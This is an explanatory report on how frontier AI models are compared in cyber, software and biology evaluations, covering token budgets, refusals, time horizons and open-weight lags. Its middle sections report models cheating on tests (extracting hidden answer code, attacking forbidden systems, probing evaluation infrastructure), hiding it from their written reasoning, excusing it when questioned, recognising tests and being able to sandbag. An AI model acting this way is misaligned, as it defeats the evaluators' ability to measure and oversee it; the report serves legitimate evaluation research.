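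Matching models by money spent comes closest to the position of a criminal with limited funds, but the result soon goes out of date. Irregular notes that a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. The cost per success also depends on the limit at which runs are stopped. On one of Irregular's challenges, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average for all runs was $40.18, because failed runs continued until they reached the limit. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit rises, the cost per success first falls, because more runs succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. Two models may reach their lowest cost per success at different limits, so a comparison at one shared limit can favor either of them.

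METR describes two further options. An evaluator can give each model enough tokens for its score to level off, then compare the scores at that point. This removes the budget from the comparison, but it wouldn't have worked for the capture-the-flag tasks, where none of the ten models' scores had levelled off. The evaluator can instead fix a score and compare the budget each model needs to reach it. This is a good way to measure how far the required budget has fallen, but it gives no figure for a model that never reaches the score, as often happens with the older model when the newer one has gained a new ability.

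For a safety decision about one model, the best-effort comparison seems the most relevant, since an attacker has no reason to use a scaffold that suits some other model. A comparison at equal tokens is better for measuring progress between generations. An evaluator who can run both could learn from how the gap changes. For example, if the gap is 30 points with a shared set-up and 15 when each model has its best one, the shared set-up was holding the older model back.

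Many published comparisons give only one score per model, at one computing budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues for publishing performance as a curve over the amount of computing used. Readers could then compare two models at any budget up to the test's limit, but only with the scaffold the evaluator chose.

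## Can a gap reflect how a model behaves and not what it can do?

Two models with the same ability can get different scores even with the same budget and scaffold. One may refuse or cheat on some tasks, or perform differently because it recognises a test. A refusal usually lowers the score. The effect of cheating depends on how the evaluator counts it, and recognising a test could raise or lower the score.

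### What "safeguards off" means

Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters that block dangerous ones. A refusal scores zero, just as a failure does, so evaluators who want to measure ability ask for a version with the safeguards off. AISI, for example, can switch off the developers' cyber filters.

Switching off a model's filters doesn't undo its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four set-ups completed requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as getting around a login system.

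| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, partly to make it refuse less. Removing Sol's filters added half a percentage point, while the extra training added more than 90 points. In a report, "safeguards off" alone could refer to either kind of change.

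Sol doesn't refuse all work of this kind, however. In a comparison without production safeguards, OpenAI reports that it scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and 30.3% on ExploitGym, which also asks models to exploit known flaws. Whether it refuses probably depends on how the request is worded and whether the setting is obviously a test. Evaluators therefore have to count refusals in their own runs instead of relying on a rate measured elsewhere.

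Testing one model with safeguards and another without can reverse their ranking. If a model can solve a share s of the tasks and refuses a share r of them regardless of difficulty, it scores s(1 − r). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym without production safeguards, 12 points more than Sol. If only Astra had been tested with safeguards and it had refused 29% of the tasks, its lead would have disappeared. If it had refused half, it would have trailed Sol by nine points. The real effect could be larger, because OpenAI says the released version of Astra refuses to write any proof-of-concept exploits.

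The opposite mistake, testing the older model with safeguards and the newer one without, exaggerates progress. Testing the public versions of both models is fair, but it measures what an ordinary user can get from each model rather than what the model can do.

### Willing but not always more skilled

GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 63 times as many of the requests as Sol with its filters on, but the two models are much closer in skill. OpenAI found that the Cyber version did better on ExploitGym, and was better at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on a test that also grades the written report, apparently because the Cyber version sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with a limit of 600.

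The previous pair of models shows the same thing. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. It described a later update as more capable too. Even the updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

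A low completion rate suggests that people will get little help by simply asking. It is very weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, and a model that has the skill could still help someone who finds a way past its refusals.

### How to count a refusal

A model may refuse some questions whichever version the evaluator gets, and its score can depend heavily on how those refusals are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 38 correct answers. The score rises to 90% if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers are counted as correct, which implies that there were 16 of them.

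| How the 16 refusals count | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Left out | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| As correct answers | 54 of 60 (90%) |

OpenAI compares the result with an expert score of 80%. Astra scores below that under the first rule and above it under the other two. On three similar tests, counting refusals as correct added 4, 7 and 15 points.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it wants an upper limit on what the model might know. That is sensible for deciding on precautions but a poor way to compare models, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

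SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological knowledge, leaves refused questions out of its scores. This is fairer if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. If a model mainly refuses the hardest ones, it ends up with an easier test than the model it is compared with. Scoring both models only on the questions that neither refused would solve this, but it would make the test smaller.

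Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has trained not to refuse, avoids most of the problem. But the different training can also change the model's skills a little. On one protein-prediction test, Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, while on another test the helpful-only version scored slightly higher. OpenAI publishes both scores, which seems the best practice.

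### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task that Sol completes 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

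METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| How cheating runs count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. They all depend on which runs METR identified as cheating, and the highest is far outside the range that its tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so Sol must have cheated in every run of those tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

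Sol's rank against other models also depends on the rule for scoring cheating. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, but it would be far ahead of both if cheating counted as success.

METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models. This conclusion is plausible, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

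### Five models, all caught cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines cheating on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, each of which has a defined scope and rules. It defines cheating as an action outside the scope, or against the rules, that serves as a shortcut to the goal. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat.

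Another AI model read the record of each run and flagged the attempts. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the number of runs as 475 per model, with these results:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
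| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum rates, because the monitor may have missed some attempts, and it may have missed more by some models than by others. For instance, AISI couldn't see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor had less evidence for those models.

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about 2 to 10 points, so the gap is probably real. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and it thinks training methods matter more. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the effects of cheating cancel out when they compare an old model with a new one.

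The rates also depend on the test. METR suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the task influence how often models cheat, and a later AISI experiment with Astra, described in the OpenAI system card, supports this. The experiment used simulated cyber tasks, with no real systems involved, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

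Common methods in the July study included searching online for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI had misconfigured one task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but if it had produced the flag, an automatic grader might have marked the task as solved.

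When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning didn't reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cheating cases. Opus 4.7, which decides at each step whether to write out its reasoning, wrote none in 87% of its cases.

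Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. If it did the same for Zero Energy, undetected cheating probably doesn't explain the Astra models' success there, though no review can rule it out.

### Four ways to score a cheating run

Once evaluators have found the cheating runs, they can count them as failures, count them as successes, leave them out or run them again. Let h be the share of runs in which the model succeeds honestly, and c the share in which it cheats. Ideally, the evaluator would know q, the share of the cheating runs that the model would have solved honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The true success rate would then be:

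$$\text{success rate without shortcuts} = h + cq$$

Each scoring rule amounts to a different assumption about q. In the invented example below, the older model succeeds honestly in 27% of its runs and cheats in 10%, and the newer one succeeds honestly in 40% and cheats in 20%. Without the shortcut, the older model would have solved the task in a fifth of its cheating runs and the newer one in a quarter.

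| Rule | Score | Assumption about q | Older | Newer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | h | 0 | 27% | 40% | 13 |
| Success | h + c | 1 | 37% | 60% | 23 |
| Exclusion | h/(1 − c) | Same success rate as in the other runs | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Rerun with the shortcut closed | h + cq | None, since the rerun measures it | 29% | 45% | 16 |

The two models can also differ in q. An evaluator who knew only h and c could narrow the true gap no further than a range of 3 points (40% against 37%) to 33 points (60% against 27%).

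METR usually counts cheating as failure, and OpenAI does the same in some of its tests. If the evaluator catches all the cheating, this rule can't overstate a model's ability, but it can understate it. A new model may therefore look more skilled than its predecessor just because it cheats less.

This could have affected the comparison between Sol and Astra. In another test in its system card, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second flag in a nearby off-limits system. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. In the ordinary version of ExploitGym, an AI judge rejects shortcuts, so any run in which Sol pursued one would have counted as a failure. Shortcuts probably explain little of Astra's 12-point lead, though, because Sol would have solved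 few problems this hard without them.

A grader that accepted either flag could have reversed the models' ranking. Sol would have ranked higher if as few as one in 40 of its attacks on the forbidden system had succeeded. A successful attack does show hacking skill, which would be useful to a criminal whether or not the model followed the test's rules. But the task was meant to measure a different skill, so evaluators should report these cases separately instead of including them in the success rate.

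Leaving out the cheating runs is misleading if models cheat mostly when they are stuck, because the remaining runs are then easier than average. Sol's cheating rate of 55.4% on very hard problems, compared with 12.6% in AISI's study, fits this pattern, but the two tests differ in many other ways. Leaving out these runs can also remove whole tasks for one model but not the other, as happened when METR tried it with Sol.

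Repeating a run until the model doesn't cheat gives the same average score on a task as leaving the cheating runs out, and the repeats might never end if the model cheats every time. A rerun is much more useful if the evaluator first removes the shortcut, and both models should then take the repaired test. This takes more work and may reveal new shortcuts, but it is the only one of the four rules that lets evaluators measure what they want to know.

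### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that evaluators can treat tests on which a model does a lot of this reasoning much like tests whose answers were in the training data. Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5.

Astra recognises some kinds of test more often than its predecessors, according to its system card. When OpenAI simulated about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw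 were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

The same problem affects Astra's clean record with the planted flag. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a cause for concern, because a later model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the simulated coding tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that a model knew it was being tested and didn't write that down.

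Most of these figures come from tests of whether a model behaves well, so they don't show how often recognition changes a score for hacking or biology. A model may notice that it is being tested and still work normally. On the planted-flag problems, Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that wrongly decides it is might give up too soon. Forkast reports that in about 70% of the cases where Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests, it was completely mistaken about what Apollo was measuring.

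A more worrying possibility is "sandbagging", in which a model hides an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI tested whether its models could do this by telling them to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and Sol. That 16-point drop is about as large as Astra's lead over Sol on FrontierCyber's Medium challenges. On an internal coding test, however, Sol didn't underperform even when instructed to.

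OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that its findings on covert underperformance come largely from tests in which the company pushed the model to do this. The findings show that Astra can hide an ability when told to, but they aren't evidence that it does so on its own.

A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one. A success is good evidence of ability once the evaluator has ruled out cheating and memorised answers. A failure may mean that the model couldn't do the task, or that it refused, gave up or held back. The Astra models' successes on Zero Energy are therefore firmer evidence than Sol's failures. Sol seems unlikely to have underperformed deliberately, since the misconduct that METR and AISI caught was aimed at passing tests. The risk is greater when a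 new model scores lower than its predecessor and the company wants to relax its safeguards as a result.

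## How is a gap turned into months, and when does it break a trend?

Evaluators often restate gaps in months, because a network defender can't tell from a gap of 20 percentage points how soon a weaker model will catch up, or whether a new model is better than past progress would predict. There are two ways to do this. One is to find an earlier model with the same score and count the months between the two releases. The other is to estimate the length of task each model can handle, then work out how long it usually takes to progress from the shorter length to the longer one.

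Matching works for a model that is behind, because earlier leading models had similar scores. It can't measure the best model's lead, since no earlier model did as well. The time-horizon method can, but it needs many tasks with known human completion times.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method that METR uses. They collected 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them and ran each model on each task about eight times. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve:

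$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the model's 50% time horizon, which is the value of t at which p is one half. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

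The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, by a factor of 4 to the power 1/β. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares this logistic curve with a simpler one, in which each extra minute of work multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, as each step does in a chain of equally hard steps on a cyber range. The simpler curve would make the 80% horizon only about three times shorter, so real success rates seem to fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

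If one organisation reports a model's 50% horizon and another reports a different model's 80% horizon, the first model's horizon will look several times longer even if the two models are equally good. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts this difference at 14 months of progress for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the growth rate of the time.

### From a ratio to months

If horizons double every D months, the gap between two models is worth:

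$$\text{months of progress}=D\,\log_2\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}}$$

AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on cyber tasks at 16 minutes. A model with a horizon of 64 minutes would have a horizon four times as long, which is two doublings. At AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, that is 9.4 months of progress. If the second model came out three months after the first, it would be 6.4 months ahead of the trend.

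The answer depends on the doubling time as much as on the models, and estimates of the doubling time have been falling.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A fourfold gap equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 16 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 9.4 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's software results, May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 8.4 months |
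| METR, mostly software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 7.2 months |

To find a doubling time, evaluators plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between them stay about the same.

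The choice of whom to time also cancels out, as long as it changes every task's time by the same factor. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At 4.7 months per doubling, switching from staff times to contractor times would look like 11 to 20 months of progress. This doesn't matter when both models are measured against the same timings, but it is a good reason not to compare a horizon from AISI with one from METR.

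ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better engineers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and change the slope too.

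A fourfold gap may also mean more at some time horizons than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar range where difficulty barely rises, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would fall within it, and my hypothetical fourfold gap would be a smaller improvement than it sounds.

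### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI used matching in July 2026 to compare two open-weight Chinese models with earlier closed ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
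| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

GLM-5.2's two lags differ because one matches it to Claude Opus 4.6 and the other to Opus 4.5, the next model down the list. Those two came out about two and a half months apart, so a fairly small drop in performance added that much to the lag. A lag found by matching can only be as precise as the spacing between the release dates of the models used.

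It does seem to reflect a real difference. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Unlike the narrow tasks, a range requires a model to plan and keep going. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked this ability or the skill for the next step. The larger token budget on the range probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since raising the limit on the narrow tasks didn't change which closed model GLM-5.2 matched.

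AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. That is statistically sound, but someone who wants to know when an open model will be able to carry out a whole attack should probably give more weight to the seven-month gap on the ranges than to the four-month gap on the narrow tasks.

The last row of the table doesn't fit AISI's headline figure of four to seven months. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best cyber models when it came out, and V4-Pro still fell short of it seven months later. Even on the narrow tasks, the newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put its lag at five to eight months.

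Other kinds of tests give different lags. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On CAISI's own software-engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, although its developer had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

AISI says the lag has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. This is plausible, though the new range is based on two models and overlaps with the old one. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months on cyber falls within the overlap.

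### Kimi K3: a large gap and a short lag

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly below the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the top US models. K3 never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models, and K3 finished one run in ten.

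The gap on the range looks much smaller when measured in months. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so K3 was roughly level with a model released five months earlier. That lag was no longer than other open models' had been, but the leading models had improved from 16 steps to 28.5 in the meantime.

Conversely, when the leading models improve slowly, a model can be a year behind but trail by only a few points. Reporting both the score gap and the lag avoids this confusion.

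UK AISI and CAISI disabled the US models' safeguards for the joint assessment, so the comparison doesn't use the versions customers get, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity*. The assessment's overall cyber rating for K3 is also based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

The Decoder suggests that K3 lagged more on hacking than on general benchmarks because of distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so there would be few advanced hacking answers to copy. Nobody has shown this, and if it did hold K3 back, the effect didn't last long.

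By December, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new ranges with better security than the old ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro in October, a lag of about four months. Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November, so the lag was about five months for anyone who wanted to run the model privately or remove its safeguards. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

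The counts behind this match are small. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro finished a range called Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points in Mythos 5's favour to 44 in K3.1 Pro's. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither solved Zero Energy, so their results there are little evidence of whether they are equal. It would be safer to say that AISI found no sign that K3.1 Pro was worse.

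AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat that spring's large gains. K3.1 Pro has now repeated them. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

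### What six long tasks can measure

AISI estimates its own time horizons from its narrow cyber tasks, at 80% reliability and with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above both trend lines.

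It is very hard to say how far above. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, only six would take eight hours or more, and both models had perfect or near-perfect scores on those six. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a given level, and the test had no tasks long enough to show where that happens for these models.

Suppose the six tasks each take a person ten hours, β is 1, and a model either solves a task or doesn't. A model with an 80% horizon of ten hours would solve all six 26% of the time. With a horizon of 100 hours it would do so 86% of the time, and with 1,000 hours, 99%. A perfect record is therefore consistent with all three horizons and sets no upper limit, which is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend so far upwards.

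The lower end is also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. If those six are unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizons for both models are too long.

The token cap affects the trend as well as the horizons. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, the doubling time might well be shorter with a higher cap, but AISI would need longer tasks to find out.

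### Why METR finds measurement getting harder

METR has hit the same ceiling with software tasks. Cotra (2026), who works there, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

At a doubling time of 4.2 months, going from five hours to 12 equals 5.3 months of progress. Replacing the 12 hours with either end of Opus 4.6's interval gives a range from about ten days to nearly 16 months. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because the two models' errors tend to go in the same direction, but it is still too large to tell whether Opus 4.6 broke the trend.

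In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came from easier tasks. In January, Cotra guessed the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low. The January guess now looks fairly good, though the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure.

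Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem, but someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Replacing tasks can also change the trend, which METR describes as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Much long work also has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore not apply to work that calls for judgement. This is less of a problem for hacking, where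 it is usually clear whether a break-in worked.

Finally, the models' own behaviour makes the estimates less reliable. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed 24-fold because of cheating, and METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that capable models may also hold back their performance when tested.

### Did spring 2026 bring a jump?

AISI described the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it had seen since testing began. It left open whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. In June, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that there had been no sudden jump and that the gains followed long-term trends. The Forum's members include Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the two models.

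*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) relies mainly on a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

These numbers support the claim about the long run but not the claim that nothing sudden happened. In a couple of months, the best models rose from 80% to 93%, going from seven points below the forecast to six points above it. Measured in odds, which account for scores nearing the 100% ceiling, that is a 3.3-fold gain, while the forecast had expected a 4.5-fold gain over the whole year. We also can't tell from programming scores whether hacking ability jumped.

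Meserole also lists software flaws that AI systems had found by themselves: one in 2024, 15 in a study from spring 2025 and about 20 by Google's Big Sleep that summer. AI systems could therefore find flaws on their own well before Mythos Preview. But different teams found these flaws with different tools and budgets, so the counts don't form a trend line against which to compare a new model.

There is better evidence for Meserole's side. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a National Cyber Security Centre finding that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. In February, before either of the disputed models came out, AISI also cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Anyone still using the 8-month figure in April would have seen a bigger break from the trend.

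The most striking evidence of a break in the trend is that no model had finished The Last Ones before April. But the task is a long chain of steps, so modest gains at each step can be enough to produce a first finish. The average number of steps completed rose a lot for a two-month period, but that rise was less dramatic than the first finish.

Two models beat the trend, which makes a fluke in one company's training a less likely explanation. Two companies reaching the same level within weeks doesn't show that the level was on trend, though a June review by Epoch AI notes that sceptics used GPT-5.5's similar scores to argue that Mythos Preview was nothing special. The two horizons also aren't independent measurements, because both depend on the same six long tasks.

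A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better on both of AISI's ranges only a month after the first report, and the improvement is probably real. AISI concludes that notable jumps don't always need a new release. A chart with one point per release can therefore make steady improvement look like a series of steps. It can also make a model look further ahead of the trend than it was, if a later checkpoint is plotted at the original release date.

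Even perfect data from April could not have distinguished a one-off jump from a faster trend, because the difference appears only in later models. After a one-off jump, they would stay the same distance above the old trend line, whereas with a faster trend they would keep moving further above it. If the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to 3.6, horizons after a year would be only 1.7 times longer than on the old trend. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty for a single model, Opus 4.5, for which METR's upper error bound was 2.3 times the central estimate.

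The later results suggest a faster trend with uneven steps. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's earlier data, though the tasks have changed. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, and Irregular rated GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly above GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra then made another large gain in September.

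The change of pace may also have begun before the spring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at general capabilities at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

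## How are models compared on biology and chemistry tasks?

Evaluators can't let a model help make a biological or chemical weapon to see whether it works. They therefore rarely have an objective measure of success, such as whether a model broke into a simulated network in a hacking test. Instead, they ask models questions, grade written plans, or measure what people can do with a model's help on harmless laboratory work. These substitutes don't always rank models in the same order.

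There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. OpenAI rates the two as one category but prioritizes its biology tests and uses them as the indicator for both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in a single domain.

### Questions with an expert baseline

The simplest format is a set of questions that human experts have also answered. For its *Trends Report*, AISI gave its open-ended questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did worse than these experts in 2022, overtook them in biology in early 2024, and scored up to 60% higher by late 2025. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts. Models took until mid-2025 to overtake the experts on questions that included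 images.

These percentages are relative to the experts' score. A model that scores 60% higher than the experts' 38% gets about 61% of the questions right, a lead of 23 percentage points.

OpenAI uses expert scores as thresholds when it decides whether a model could meaningfully help a novice. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra did on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

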